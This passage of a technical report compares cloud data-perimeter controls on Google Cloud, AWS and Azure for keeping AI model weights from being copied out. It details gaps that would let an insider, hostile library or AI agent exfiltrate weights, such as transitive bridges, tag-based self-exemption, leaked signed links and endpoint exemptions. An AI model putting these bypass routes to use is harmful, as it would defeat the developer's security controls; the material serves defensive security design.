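Before Google introduced directional rules, customers connected perimeters with bridges. A bridge links chosen projects in different perimeters and gives each project equal access to the others, so data can move both ways.

According to Google Cloud's *Sharing across perimeters with bridges*, if one bridge joins projects A and B and another joins B and C, nothing can pass between A and C, because no bridge connects them directly. This is true only of a single request. A program could copy a file from A to B, and a program in B could later copy it to C, each using a permitted bridge. In a lattice, two projects must have the same label if data may flow both ways between them. The two bridges therefore give A, B and C the same label, even though the perimeter still refuses a direct request from A to C.

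Google's own example has the same property. A bridge joins a project in an outer perimeter to a "sink" project in a private perimeter, which also contains a project with private data. Machines in the outer perimeter cannot read the private project's buckets. However, data moves freely within a perimeter, so someone with the right permissions could copy private files to the sink and from there to the outer perimeter.

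To control the direction in which data can be copied across a bridge, Google Cloud recommends combining the bridge with permissions on the identity that makes the copy. This would work, but it relies on the ordinary permission system, which the perimeter was supposed to back up. An ingress or egress rule can itself limit the direction, as well as the identity, service and method.

Bridges also cannot join projects in different organisations or under different scoped policies, so a developer cannot use them to share with a supplier. Under Google Cloud's *Rules for including VPC networks in service perimeters*, individual networks cannot join a bridge, and a project that belongs to a bridge cannot have its networks added to a perimeter. Google Cloud now presents ingress and egress rules as a simpler replacement for arrangements that used to need bridges. A developer therefore has little reason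 to build a new bridge to a weights project and good reason to replace any existing one with these rules.

### Health data and two levels of secrecy

One of Google's examples comes close to a system with two security levels. A hospital group, say, keeps patient records in one perimeter and anonymised data in another, and shares the anonymised data with a partner organisation. Google Cloud connects them as follows:

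1. The health-data perimeter has an egress rule that allows any identity to use every storage method on the anonymised-data project.
2. The anonymised-data perimeter has an ingress rule that accepts only writes from the health-data project. Both perimeters must agree, so only writes get through, despite the asterisk in the first rule.
3. The anonymised-data perimeter has an egress rule that allows any identity to write to the partner's project.

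No rule allows a direct copy from the health-data perimeter to the partner, so a hijacked program on a health-data machine can get records only as far as the anonymised-data project. Sending them on to the partner requires a second request from a client inside the anonymised-data perimeter. The hospital can inspect or delay files at this intermediate stop.

The example breaks the secrecy-level rule against writing down, though, because it lets every identity write data from the patient-records perimeter to the less secret one. It needs some such exception because anonymising data is a form of Sandhu's sanitizing.

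The perimeter does not check whether data has been anonymised, because its rules can specify identities, networks, services, methods and projects, but not contents. In practice, the people and programs with permission to write to the anonymised-data bucket decide what counts as anonymised. If a researcher copies raw records there, by mistake or on purpose, the same rules apply to them as to anonymised records.

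The hospital could do better by making the service account of its anonymising software the only principal named in the first two rules, and preventing staff from using that account. Everyone else could no longer move data down a level. The software would then be a trusted program in Bell's sense, and the hospital would have to test it as one. Google Cloud recommends its Sensitive Data Protection service for finding and removing identifying details, but a perimeter cannot require that a file has passed through that service.

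An AI developer could use the same layout, with the weights in one perimeter and evaluation results for outside partners in another. Checking what leaves would be easier than in the hospital's case, because it can be hard to tell whether a medical record still identifies someone, whereas a table of test scores is usually thousands or millions of times smaller than the model that produced it. A daily limit on the total volume of data leaving would catch a complete set of weights even if someone had encrypted it or split it into pieces. The developer would have to build that limit into the checking program, since perimeter rules have no field for size.

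### How much discretion users keep

For the services on its restricted list, an enforced perimeter with no exceptions leaves users no discretion, which is the first condition for mandatory confinement. The copy from A to B fails no matter what permissions the owners of the two buckets grant.

A principal that can read the weights regains discretion over them if it matches an egress rule that allows writing or an ingress rule that allows reading. A bridge to a project that holds the weights also gives such a principal discretion, at least to copy them to the linked projects. Read-only egress rules and write-only ingress rules do not give this discretion, so a developer can use them to bring in datasets and accept files from partners and still satisfy the condition for Cloud Storage.

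Rules that name groups are harder to judge because whoever manages the group decides who can use the exception, and that may be a team leader with access to the weights. Google Cloud describes identity groups as a convenience for managing users who need similar access. The rule stays the same when the group's membership changes, so a review of the perimeter's rules would not reveal that more people can now use the exception. Naming individual principals is safer for an exception that lets weights out.

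The size of the perimeter matters because an egress rule without a working source restriction applies to every client inside it. If the marketing department needs to upload videos to an agency's project and the rule covers any identity, the training machines can write to that project too. A smaller perimeter for the weights, with its own short list of exceptions, avoids this but requires more administration. Packt calls a single large perimeter the simplest to run, and fewer boundaries mean fewer rules to get wrong.

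Pressure to add exceptions will continue, because a blocked request often means that someone's work has stopped. Google's October 2026 update includes a tool that examines a blocked request and proposes a rule to allow it. Lagonsin reports that the tool drafts narrow rules and lets administrators test them first, and that Google expects it to cut the time to resolve a blocked request from days to minutes. Narrow drafts are better than the asterisks that hurried administrators might otherwise use. However, a tool that works from the request and the perimeter's settings cannot determine whether the request was legitimate, and could propose an equally narrow exception for an attempted theft. The person who approves the rule therefore needs to find out what the request was for, and should not be someone who can read the weights.

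## AWS: organisation-wide policies and tests on who owns the target

An AWS perimeter is the combined effect of three kinds of policy, which customers write to limit principals, resources and networks. AWS has no single object equivalent to a Google perimeter. A customer who writes only one or two kinds of policy leaves some copies to outside accounts unchecked.

### Policies on principals, resources and networks

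A service control policy (SCP) limits what the organisation's own principals may do. It applies to every principal in the accounts it covers, including each account's root user, the login with full control of that account. A resource control policy (RCP) limits what anyone may do to the organisation's resources. When AWS (2024) introduced RCPs, it gave the example of a rule that blocks outside principals from the organisation's storage buckets, even if a bucket's own policy allows access. Administrators can attach either type of policy to the whole organisation, an organisational unit (a named group of accounts) or a single account.

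Machines in a private network can reach S3, AWS's object storage service, through a private endpoint, which AWS calls a VPC endpoint. The endpoint's policy limits which principals may use it and which resources they may reach through it. The policy doesn't affect requests that leave the network by another route.

None of these policies grants access. According to AWS's *Resource control policies (RCPs)*, effective permissions are those allowed both by SCPs and RCPs and by the ordinary policies on principals and resources. AWS refuses a request unless an ordinary policy allows it, and an explicit deny in any applicable policy overrides every allow. A security team can therefore write one deny at the top of the organisation without reading the thousands of policies below it. A bucket's owner can still write a policy that allows public access, but AWS will refuse any request that the deny covers.

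AWS summarises the aim of a perimeter in a formula:

Access in the perimeter ⇒ (trusted identity) ∧ (trusted resource) ∧ (expected network)

The arrow points one way because a request must meet all three conditions and also needs ordinary permission. Trusted identities are the organisation's own principals and AWS services acting for it. Trusted resources belong to the organisation or to AWS services acting for it. Expected networks are the organisation's offices, data centres and private cloud networks, and the networks of AWS services acting for it.

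### Six objectives

AWS's *Establish permissions guardrails using data perimeters* splits the three conditions into six objectives. Each objective has a policy type that enforces it and condition keys, which are facts about a request that the policy can test.

| Condition | Objective | Policy type | Main condition keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted identities | Only trusted identities can reach the organisation's resources | RCP | `aws:PrincipalOrgID`, `aws:PrincipalIsAWSService`, `aws:SourceOrgID` |
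| Trusted identities | Only trusted identities can use its networks | Endpoint policy | `aws:PrincipalOrgID`, `aws:PrincipalIsAWSService` |
| Trusted resources | Its identities can reach only trusted resources | SCP | `aws:ResourceOrgID` |
| Trusted resources | Its networks give access only to trusted resources | Endpoint policy | `aws:ResourceOrgID` |
| Expected networks | Its identities can act only from expected networks | SCP | `aws:SourceIp`, `aws:SourceVpc`, `aws:SourceVpce`, `aws:VpceOrgID`, `aws:ViaAWSService` |
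| Expected networks | Its resources accept requests only from expected networks | RCP | The same keys, plus `aws:PrincipalIsAWSService` |

Each condition needs two policies because an organisation can attach policies only to things it owns. In the two-bucket example, the employer's RCPs don't apply to the engineer's private bucket B, but the employer owns the engineer's work identity, so an SCP can stop that identity from writing to B. If a stranger tries to read bucket A, the employer's SCPs don't apply to the stranger, so an RCP protects the bucket instead.

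### Blocking writes to outside buckets

A developer whose organisation has the identifier `o-exampleorgid` could attach this SCP to the whole organisation:

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "NoWritesToOutsideBuckets",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "s3:PutObject",
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringNotEqualsIfExists": {
          "aws:ResourceOrgID": "o-exampleorgid"
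        }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The date is the version of the policy language, and `Sid` is a label. The statement denies `s3:PutObject`, the permission to write an object, on any bucket if the condition is true. To test the condition, AWS compares the identifier of the organisation that owns the target bucket with the one in the policy. If they differ, AWS refuses the write.

An engineer's private account probably doesn't belong to any organisation, in which case the request has no `aws:ResourceOrgID` to compare. The deny still applies, because a "not equals" test counts as true when the key is missing. AWS adds `IfExists` to its sample policy only to make clear that the deny is meant to apply in this case.

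AWS's sample denies every action on outside resources, including reads, so it also keeps staff from downloading tampered datasets or software from an outside bucket. Administrators don't have to list every action that could move data out. The narrower policy above still allows reads from outside, so it follows the two-label lattice more closely, and a developer whose training jobs read many public datasets may prefer it.

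The broad version soon needs exceptions. For example, it would block access to the AWS-owned buckets where SageMaker AI, AWS's machine-learning platform, keeps a collection of pre-trained models. The administrator can exempt those buckets by name with `NotResource`, a list of resources that the statement skips. AWS's *Unlock new possibilities* explains that SCPs have accepted this element only since AWS extended their language in 2025.

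An exception for a business partner's bucket needs a further check, because if the partner deletes the bucket, someone else could create one with the same name and the exception would cover it. AWS's sample policy therefore includes a second statement that denies access to the named bucket unless the partner's account owns it.

Unlike Google's egress rules, these exceptions can name a single bucket. But the AWS sample exempts that bucket for every action, including writes. An administrator whose jobs only need to read the partner's dataset should exempt only reads.

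AWS limits the length and number of SCPs, which restricts how many exceptions customers can list. In May 2026 it doubled both limits, to 10,240 characters per SCP and ten SCPs per root, organisational unit or account, according to FinOps Weekly's *AWS Updates 2026-05-21* (2026).

### Keeping outside identities away from the weights

The matching RCP protects the developer's own buckets:

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
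  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "OnlyOurIdentities",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Principal": "*",
      "Action": "s3:*",
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringNotEqualsIfExists": {
          "aws:PrincipalOrgID": "o-exampleorgid"
        },
        "BoolIfExists": {
          "aws:PrincipalIsAWSService": "false"
        }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The resource control policy (RCP) denies every S3 action to any principal that is neither in the developer's organisation nor an AWS service. If a researcher shares the weights bucket with a friend's account, the RCP denies the friend's request even though the bucket policy allows it.

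The second test needs `IfExists` to block anonymous requests, which have neither key. With `BoolIfExists`, the missing service key counts as a match, so the deny applies and a bucket that someone has made public by mistake stays closed to them. With plain `Bool`, the test would fail, so the deny would not apply and anyone could read the bucket. AWS also warns against wildcards in the keys that identify an organisation or account, because an asterisk may match any value.

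The developer should extend the RCP to the Security Token Service, which issues temporary credentials. If the policy on a role (an identity that other principals can take on) admits an outside account, someone from that account could assume the role and then count as one of the organisation's own principals. An RCP can prevent this, and Native's *AWS RCP Support by Service* recommends the same `aws:PrincipalOrgID` test for this service.

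### Requests from the training network

Suppose the developer applies both policies to its whole organisation. Its training machines reach S3 through a VPC endpoint, whose policy allows a request only if `aws:PrincipalOrgID` and `aws:ResourceOrgID` both match the developer's organisation ID. Every identity also has the ordinary permissions it needs.

A training job can copy the weights from bucket A to a backup bucket in another of the developer's accounts. The principal and both buckets belong to the organisation, so neither deny rule applies and the endpoint allows the request. The same policies apply to new accounts as soon as they join the organisation.

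The boundary covers the whole organisation, however, so a job could still copy the weights to a bucket in a marketing account. To narrow it, the developer can put the accounts that handle the weights in their own organisational unit and test `aws:ResourceOrgPaths` and `aws:PrincipalOrgPaths`, which give an account's position in the organisation. AWS recommends including the organisation's identifier in these paths, because two organisations can have units with the same identifier.

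When the engineer uses a work identity to copy the weights from A to private bucket B, both the SCP and the endpoint policy deny the write. The SCP would also deny it from a home connection, because it applies to the work identity on any network. A Google perimeter does not check an upload from a home laptop to B, and the SCP does not check one made with a private identity.

Suppose a hostile software library runs inside a training job that has read the weights with its own identity. The library tries to upload them to a bucket in its author's account, using credentials from that account. The developer's SCPs do not apply to the author's identity, and its RCPs do not apply to the author's bucket. Only the endpoint policy can refuse the request, and it does so because neither the principal nor the bucket belongs to the developer's organisation. The endpoint policy does not check requests that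 reach S3 by another route.

### The warning about comparing the two keys

An administrator might write the endpoint policy without the organisation's identifier by denying any request in which `aws:ResourceOrgID` differs from `aws:PrincipalOrgID`. This rule looks like a general ban on crossing between organisations, and it would stop the engineer's copy from A to B.

An endpoint policy that denies requests when the principal and the bucket have different organisation identifiers doesn't stop the hostile library if its author's account belongs to an organisation. The principal and the bucket then both have the author's organisation identifier, so the deny doesn't apply. AWS warns against using this comparison in endpoint policies for that reason. The comparison is safe in a service control policy (SCP), because SCPs bind only the developer's own principals, so the principal's identifier is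 always the developer's.

AWS suggests a condition that tests each key against the organisation's actual identifier. Used in a deny, it refuses a request only if both keys name some other organisation, because every test in a condition must be true for the deny to apply. An endpoint policy that instead allows requests only when both keys name the developer's organisation is stricter:

| Principal's organisation | Target's organisation | Deny if the keys differ | Deny if both are foreign | Allow only if both are the developer's |
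|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's | Developer's | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Developer's | Outside | Refused | Passes | Refused |
| Outside | Developer's | Refused | Passes | Refused |
| Outside | The same outside organisation | Passes | Refused | Refused |

The SCP and the RCP refuse the two mixed requests that pass AWS's suggested deny, so the three policies complement each other. The stricter endpoint policy repeats those checks, which helps if someone later makes a mistake in the SCP or the RCP.

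### AWS services that act for the customer

Many requests for a customer's data come from AWS's own services, and a perimeter that refused them all would break much of the cloud. A service can make such a request in four ways:

| How the service makes the request | Key that recognises it | SCPs apply | RCPs apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under its own identity, called a service principal | `aws:PrincipalIsAWSService` | No | Yes |
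| With the credentials of the customer's principal, called a forwarded request | `aws:ViaAWSService` | Yes | Yes |
| With a service role, which the customer creates for it | Neither; the customer can tag the role | Yes | Yes |
| With a service-linked role, which has permissions tied to that service | Neither | No | No |

CloudTrail, which records activity in an account, writes its logs to the customer's bucket as the service principal `cloudtrail.amazonaws.com`. This principal belongs to no customer's organisation, so the RCP above would block these writes without the test on `aws:PrincipalIsAWSService`.

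That test alone allows too many requests. A stranger could set up the same service in another account and point it at the developer's bucket, and the request would come from the same service principal. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, because a trusted service uses its access for the wrong customer. The `aws:SourceOrgID` key identifies the organisation for which the service is acting, so the developer adds a second statement to the RCP that denies requests from AWS services if this key does not name its own organisation. The administrator has to write this statement by hand because, according to Native, the ready-made rules in Control Tower, AWS's tool for managing many accounts, do not include it for S3.

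A weights bucket probably needs very few AWS services. The key `aws:PrincipalServiceName` lets the developer admit CloudTrail, say, and refuse every other service principal.

Athena, which runs queries on files in S3, can query a developer's data through forwarded requests. The principal is still the developer's, so `aws:PrincipalIsAWSService` is false and `aws:PrincipalOrgID` is the ID of the developer's organisation. The RCP therefore treats a forwarded request like one that the user sent directly. But the forwarded request comes from AWS's network, so a rule that accepts only the developer's networks would refuse it unless the administrator uses `aws:ViaAWSService` to make an exception.

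Data that a service sends out under its own identity is harder to control, because SCPs don't apply to service principals. The ban on outside targets therefore doesn't stop a service from delivering data to an outside bucket. But someone has to set up the delivery first, normally through one of the developer's own principals, and an SCP can limit which principals may do so.

### Newer network keys

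The older keys `aws:SourceVpc` and `aws:SourceVpce` identify one private network or one endpoint. A company with hundreds of networks had to list them all and change the policy whenever it added one. AWS's *Use scalable controls to help prevent access from unexpected networks* introduces three keys that test who owns the endpoint instead:

- `aws:VpceAccount` gives the account that owns it.
- `aws:VpceOrgPaths` gives that account's position in the organisation.
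- `aws:VpceOrgID` gives the organisation.

AWS's sample RCP uses the last of these to deny S3 requests unless they come from the company's own internet addresses or through an endpoint its organisation owns. It exempts service principals, forwarded requests and any principal with the tag `network-perimeter-exception` set to `true`. This rule stops an outsider with a stolen work password, who would pass the `aws:PrincipalOrgID` test.

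For model weights, allowing access from company internet addresses is too permissive, because any laptop in the office could download the files. A developer can apply a stricter policy, without those addresses, to the accounts that hold the weights, so that reads have to come through a VPC endpoint. Machines in company buildings can also reach endpoints over a private connection to AWS, so the developer has to decide which machines may use that route.

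Not every AWS service supports the new keys. AWS advises using them only in policies where every service supports them, because a deny statement like the one in its sample could otherwise block staff from using an unsupported service at all. That mistake would interrupt work but wouldn't expose the weights.

In June, AWS (2026) extended RCPs to sign-in for its web console, so an organisation can refuse logins from unexpected networks. AWS applies the policies at sign-in and at each request for new credentials during the session. Customers can combine them with Management Console Private Access, which limits which accounts people can sign in to from the company's network. Together they make it harder for an engineer to open a private account in a browser at work.

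### What resource control policies cover

RCPs apply only to services on AWS's list. The list had five services in November 2024. An earlier version of AWS's *Resource control policies (RCPs)* had 25 entries in July 2026, Native counted 44 in August, and AWS's European documentation site had 62 in October:

| Purpose | Entries | Services |
|---|---|---|
| Storage, databases and search | 11 | S3, DynamoDB, DynamoDB Accelerator, Aurora DSQL, MemoryDB, Timestream for InfluxDB, OpenSearch Service, OpenSearch Serverless, CloudSearch, Kendra, Cloud Directory |
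| Keys, identity and security | 11 | Key Management Service, Secrets Manager, Security Token Service, Sign-In, IAM Roles Anywhere, Cognito, Cognito User Pools, Private CA Connector for Active Directory, WAF, Firewall Manager, Inspector Scan |
| Software development | 7 | Elastic Container Registry, Elastic Container Registry Public, CodeArtifact, CodeBuild, CodeCommit, CodePipeline, AppConfig |
| Ready-made AI services | 7 | Comprehend, Comprehend Medical, Personalize, Polly, Textract, Transcribe, Translate |
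| Messages, streams and transfers | 7 | SQS, EventBridge, Data Firehose, Kinesis Video Streams, Transfer Family, Simple Workflow Service, User Notifications |
| Monitoring and operations | 8 | CloudWatch Logs, CloudTrail Data Service, Network Synthetic Monitor, X-Ray, Health, Fault Injection Service, Resource Groups, Support |
| Scaling and costs | 6 | EC2 Auto Scaling, Auto Scaling, Compute Optimizer, Budgets, Cost Optimization Hub, Pricing Calculator |
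| Desktops, games and content delivery | 5 | AppStream, WorkSpaces, GameLift Servers, CloudFront, Cloud Map |

The two most important services for a weights file are S3, which stores it, and the Key Management Service, which can hold the key that encrypts it. An RCP that covers the key adds a second barrier, because an outsider who gains access to the bucket still can't decrypt the file. RCPs don't apply to keys that AWS creates and manages on a customer's behalf, so the developer should encrypt the weights with a key it manages itself.

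The list omits SageMaker and Bedrock, AWS's two main machine-learning platforms, as well as EC2 (virtual machines), Lambda (small programs run on demand) and SNS (messaging). The owner of a Lambda function can admit an outside account in the function's own policy, and no RCP overrides that choice. The security team can write restrictions into each such policy, but must then stop the owners from removing them.

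An RCP that names only S3 actions has no effect on DynamoDB, so someone has to track which services RCPs support and update the policy as AWS adds more. AWS also recommends testing RCPs on individual accounts before applying them to the whole organisation, which slows the work further.

### Where users still have discretion

For S3 requests that the policies check, an organisation with all three policies and no exceptions meets the first condition, no user discretion. The engineer cannot write to B with a work identity, give an outsider access to A, or use a private identity through the training network's endpoint. The organisation's management account is exempt from these SCPs and RCPs, so it should not hold weights.

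Exceptions give back some of this discretion, and those based on tags are easy to overlook. Under AWS's sample network rule, whoever can put the exception tag on a principal decides who may read the buckets from unexpected networks. An engineer who can read the weights and tag the role they use could exempt themselves without changing the RCP. AWS also counts tags that a principal receives when a temporary session starts, so the developer must control those as well. Naming the exempt roles in the policy would take more space but leave the decision with the security team.

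For services that RCPs don't cover, resource owners can still grant access that an RCP would block. An SCP can prevent this indirectly by forbidding staff to edit the policies on those resources. AWS is also offering a limited number of customers a version in which AWS manages the SCPs and RCPs. According to AWS's *Managed policies for your organization*, these policies prevent project owners and team members from undermining AWS's default protections.

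AWS announced two changes for AI agents in December 2026. One is Greenlight, a service meant to stop agents from exceeding the limits their operators set (ICTjournal, *AWS lance de nouveaux outils pour fiabiliser et sécuriser les agents IA*, 2026). The other is a preview that gives each agent or program its own identity (林, *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證*, 2026). Like Google's agent identities, these identities should allow narrower exceptions than a role shared by several programs does.

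The new credentials are short-lived, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen one. 林 reports that services that check the credentials can shorten their lifetime to as little as 15 minutes. Even then, an agent with access to the weights and a matching exception could copy a terabyte in that time at ordinary cloud speeds.

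## Azure: private endpoints, tenant restrictions and network security perimeters

Azure has no single rule that checks whether the customer's own organisation owns the target of every request. To match a Google perimeter or the three AWS policies, a developer has to combine network, sign-in and storage controls, most of which cover only one way of making a copy.

In Azure, a tenant is a company's directory of identities in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service. Each subscription belongs to one tenant. Files sit in a container, Azure's equivalent of a bucket, and containers sit in a storage account, which despite its name is a resource inside a subscription. The two buckets of the earlier example become storage account A, which holds the weights, and storage account B, in a private tenant that the engineer owns.

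### What a private endpoint does

A private endpoint gives an Azure resource a private address on the customer's virtual network. Microsoft's *Secure your Azure Private Link deployment* explains that the endpoint maps to a single resource, not the whole service. An endpoint for one resource therefore cannot carry a request to another. By contrast, an AWS endpoint for S3 can reach any customer's buckets unless its policy restricts access.

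This mapping prevents exfiltration only through the endpoint itself, although Microsoft's product page describes it as "eliminating the threat of data exfiltration". A training machine with internet access can still reach B at its public address, because creating an endpoint for A closes none of the machine's other routes. Durkan (2026), in *Azure VNET Integration Doesn’t Mean Your Resources Are Private*, likewise explains that private endpoints govern who can reach a service, while a different feature governs where traffic can go.

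The endpoint doesn't close A's own public address either. Microsoft advises customers to disable public access to the resource once the private connection works. It also warns that a mistake in the network's name lookups can send traffic over the public internet. If the developer has disabled public access, A rejects that traffic, which is safer.

### Endpoints that cross tenants

A private endpoint can connect to a resource in another tenant. Microsoft's *Limit cross-tenant private endpoint connections in Azure* describes two ways a rogue administrator could misuse this. An endpoint on the company's network could connect to a service in an outside tenant, or an endpoint in an outside tenant could connect to the company's own storage. For the first, the company must have granted the right to create endpoints on its network, and for the second, write access to the storage account.

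Microsoft recommends a rule against each in Azure Policy, a service that checks proposed changes to resources and can refuse them:

- The first rule refuses a new private endpoint if the service it leads to is in a different subscription from the endpoint.
- The second rule refuses approval of a connection to one of the company's services if the endpoint is in a different subscription from the service.

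Because the rules compare subscriptions rather than tenants, they also block connections between two of the company's own subscriptions. Microsoft suggests assigning the rules to the top-level management group, which contains all the company's subscriptions, and granting exemptions where necessary. The alternative is a list of allowed subscriptions, which someone would have to update whenever the company adds a subscription.

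The company always owns one side of the connection, so comparing the two subscriptions is safe, unlike the comparison of condition keys that AWS warns against in endpoint policies.

The second rule is harder to use. Each service needs its own version, and App Service, which hosts web applications, doesn't support it. Azure's web portal leaves out the endpoint's identifier, so the rule blocks even legitimate approvals made there, and administrators have to use the command line. The rule also interferes with Data Factory and Synapse Analytics, two data-processing services that create their own endpoints, so Microsoft recommends recording violations instead of refusing them. A record may come too late to stop someone from copying model weights. A developer could refuse violations in the subscriptions that hold weights and exempt the subscriptions that run the data services.

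Both rules apply when someone changes a configuration, whereas a Google perimeter checks each request. An endpoint created before the developer introduced the rules keeps working until someone removes it.

### Tenant restrictions and requests without a sign-in

Tenant restrictions limit which other companies' tenants people can sign in to from a company's devices and networks. Microsoft's *Set up tenant restrictions v2* describes how a sign-in request carries a header that names the company's tenant and its policy. Entra ID blocks the sign-in if the policy doesn't allow the account and the outside tenant.

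Either a proxy on the company's network or Microsoft's Global Secure Access software adds the header. Skyhigh Security's guide for users of its proxy, *Tenant Restrictions in Microsoft O365*, lists four Microsoft sign-in domains that the proxy should send the header to. A laptop that reaches those domains by another route sends no header, so Entra ID has no restriction to apply.

Controlling sign-in is weaker than controlling access to data, because someone could sign in elsewhere and bring the resulting token, a temporary proof of identity, onto the company's network. A Microsoft preview feature blocks such tokens, as well as anonymous access to SharePoint files and Teams meetings. In the version that uses Global Secure Access, data protection covers Microsoft Graph, the programming interface to services such as Microsoft 365, according to a Microsoft statement reproduced in *Microsoft Entra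 Documentation Changes* (2026). Neither description includes Azure Storage.

Storage also accepts requests without a sign-in. Each storage account has keys that give full access to its data. Anyone with a key can create a shared access signature (SAS), a signed link that grants chosen permissions until it expires. A program using a key or a signed link sends its request straight to the storage service, so the request never goes through the domains where the proxy adds the header.

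The owner of B creates B's keys and links, and the developer can't invalidate them from its own tenant, so it has to prevent its machines from reaching B. Tenant restrictions still help against an employee who logs in to a personal Azure account in a browser, but they do little against a malicious software library that contains a working link to B.

### Network security perimeters

An Azure network security perimeter covers less than Google's similar-sounding product. It groups Azure's platform services, such as storage accounts and key vaults (which hold encryption keys), and limits traffic through their public addresses. Once an administrator enforces the perimeter, it denies all public traffic in both directions by default. Resources inside the perimeter can communicate with each other if they use managed identities, which Azure issues so that nobody has to store a password.

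Each member follows a profile, a set of access rules. Inbound rules can specify IP addresses or subscriptions, and outbound rules can specify hostnames. A rule can't specify a user or type of operation, so the developer can't write the equivalent of Google's read-only exception. A subscription rule admits every resource in that subscription.

As with Google's ingress rules, an inbound exception, such as one for the developer's office addresses, can let the weights out. Signed links make this exception riskier. The perimeter rejects signed links between members and under subscription rules, but Microsoft lists no such ban for address rules. Anyone using a machine in the office could therefore download the weights with a leaked link.

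Outbound rules need similar care. Microsoft's instructions for Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, list `*.blob.core.windows.net` among the common hostnames to allow. Different customers' storage accounts share that ending, so the rule would match B as well as the developer's own accounts. The instructions also advise customers to allow only the hostnames they need and to keep dependent services inside the perimeter. A developer should list each storage account's full hostname. Even then, the rule checks only the hostname, whereas the AWS policies check who owns the target.

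#### Training machines and private endpoints

An Azure perimeter, unlike a Google one, can't include the training machine. Journey of the Geek's *Network Security Perimeters*, a series by an Azure practitioner, distinguishes platform services that run the customer's code from those that only hold its data, and recommends perimeters mainly for the second kind. If a training job reads the weights from account A and uploads them to account B, A's perimeter doesn't check the upload, because A isn't involved in it.

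The perimeter also doesn't check the read if the machine uses a private endpoint. Microsoft exempts this traffic from perimeter rules because it considers the traffic highly secure. This makes sense for a product that replaces each resource's public firewall, since someone has already created and approved the private connection. But the approval only establishes that a network may connect to A, and doesn't limit what a program on that network does with the weights afterwards.

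The exemption also applies to an endpoint in an outside tenant. If someone with write access to A approves such an endpoint, its traffic bypasses the perimeter, although the caller still needs permission to read the data. A developer that uses a perimeter therefore also needs the Azure Policy rule against these approvals.

#### Transition and enforced modes

A resource joins a perimeter in transition mode, formerly called learning mode, unless the administrator chooses otherwise. In this mode, Azure logs what the perimeter rules would do and falls back on the resource's own firewall when no rule allows a request. The result depends on the resource's public access setting, as Microsoft's *Transition to a network security perimeter in Azure* sets out:

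| Public access setting | Outside any perimeter | Transition mode | Enforced mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Enabled` | Inbound: resource's own rules. Outbound: allowed | Inbound: perimeter rules, then the resource's own. Outbound: allowed | Perimeter rules both ways |
| `Disabled` | Inbound: denied. Outbound: allowed | Inbound: perimeter rules. Outbound: allowed | Perimeter rules both ways |
| `SecuredByPerimeter` | Denied both ways | Perimeter rules both ways | Perimeter rules both ways |

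`Disabled` doesn't restrict outbound traffic until the administrator enforces the perimeter. `SecuredByPerimeter` is the best choice for a new weights account because it closes the account's public address even before anyone adds the account to a perimeter. Journey of the Geek suggests using Azure Policy to audit or require this setting.

Large companies have found it hard to adopt enforced mode for network security perimeters because it also blocks diagnostic logs unless their destination is in the same perimeter. Companies usually send logs from many subscriptions to one central store, and that store, like any resource, can belong to only one perimeter. Journey of the Geek says enforced mode was close to a non-starter for enterprises until very recently.

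A perimeter link lets members of two network security perimeters exchange traffic, and Azure writes the matching rules automatically. Journey of the Geek described the feature in July 2026 as a few weeks into public preview. According to Microsoft, the owner of the other perimeter has to approve the link, unless the administrator who creates it already has permission to link to that perimeter. The administrator can choose which profiles accept inbound traffic on each side, or use an asterisk to include them all. A storage account that holds model weights and only needs to send logs shouldn't be in a profile that accepts traffic from the log perimeter. The preview allows ten links per perimeter, which is far too few for a large company's central logs.

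#### Services covered in 2026

Perimeters became generally available in August 2025, and TJ (2025), in *Protect your Storage accounts using network security perimeter*, announced full support for storage accounts on 8 September. In May 2026, Microsoft's list had ten entries:

| Status | Services |
|---|---|
| Generally available | Storage, Key Vault, Azure Monitor, AI Search, Event Hubs, Service Bus, Microsoft Foundry |
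| Public preview | Cosmos DB, SQL Database, Azure OpenAI |

By June, Microsoft had added App Configuration, which stores application settings, in preview. Azure Machine Learning was not on the May list. Storage and key management, the services that matter most for a weights file, have full support, but the list is much shorter than the one for AWS's resource control policies, which has 62 entries.

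For storage accounts, the perimeter covers all operations over HTTPS and blocks other protocols. It doesn't apply to unmanaged disks, an older type of virtual disk kept as a file in a storage account, so Microsoft advises against keeping them in a protected account. Azure Backup doesn't work with protected accounts, so a developer may be tempted to keep backup copies of the weights outside the perimeter.

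### Storage settings that affect copying

An administrator sets **permitted copy scope** on the destination account to limit the sources from which it accepts copies, for example to the same tenant. Microsoft describes its purpose as keeping out unwanted data. The setting can protect the account that holds the weights from tampered files, but it doesn't stop someone from copying the weights to an outside account. Only the owner of the outside account could use it to refuse them.

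Cross-tenant replication is a more direct concern. Azure's object replication automatically copies new and changed files from one container to another, so if it crosses tenants, one configuration change can deliver every future version of the weights to an outside account. Microsoft has disabled cross-tenant replication by default for storage accounts created after 15 December 2023. Older accounts still allow it unless someone has set `AllowCrossTenantReplication` to false, which is possible only after deleting any existing cross-tenant arrangements. The setting works on the source as well as the destination, so the developer doesn't need B's owner to block the copying. Network security perimeters add a second barrier, because a protected account can't take part in any object replication.

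**Shared keys** remain valid unless the developer sets `AllowSharedKeyAccess` to false, according to Microsoft's *Prevent Shared Key authorization for an Azure Storage account*. Insiders with the built-in roles for managing a storage account have no direct access to its files through those roles, but they can list the account's keys, and anyone with a key can read everything. Disabling shared keys stops those keys and any links signed with them from working.

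A signed-in user can still create another kind of link, a user delegation SAS. A newer version works only for one named Entra identity and lasts at most seven days, according to Petri's *User-Bound User Delegation SAS in Azure Storage*. Identities in other tenants can use it only if an administrator allows this. These restrictions reduce the damage from a leaked link, but the person who creates it still chooses the recipient.

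A service endpoint policy comes closest to a rule about destinations. Service endpoints, an older alternative to private endpoints, give a subnet (a section of a virtual network) a direct route to a service's public addresses. Journey of the Geek criticises them because this route bypasses the customer's firewall and can reach any customer's storage. The policy limits the route to approved storage accounts, resource groups or subscriptions, and Azure refuses requests from the subnet to any other storage account.

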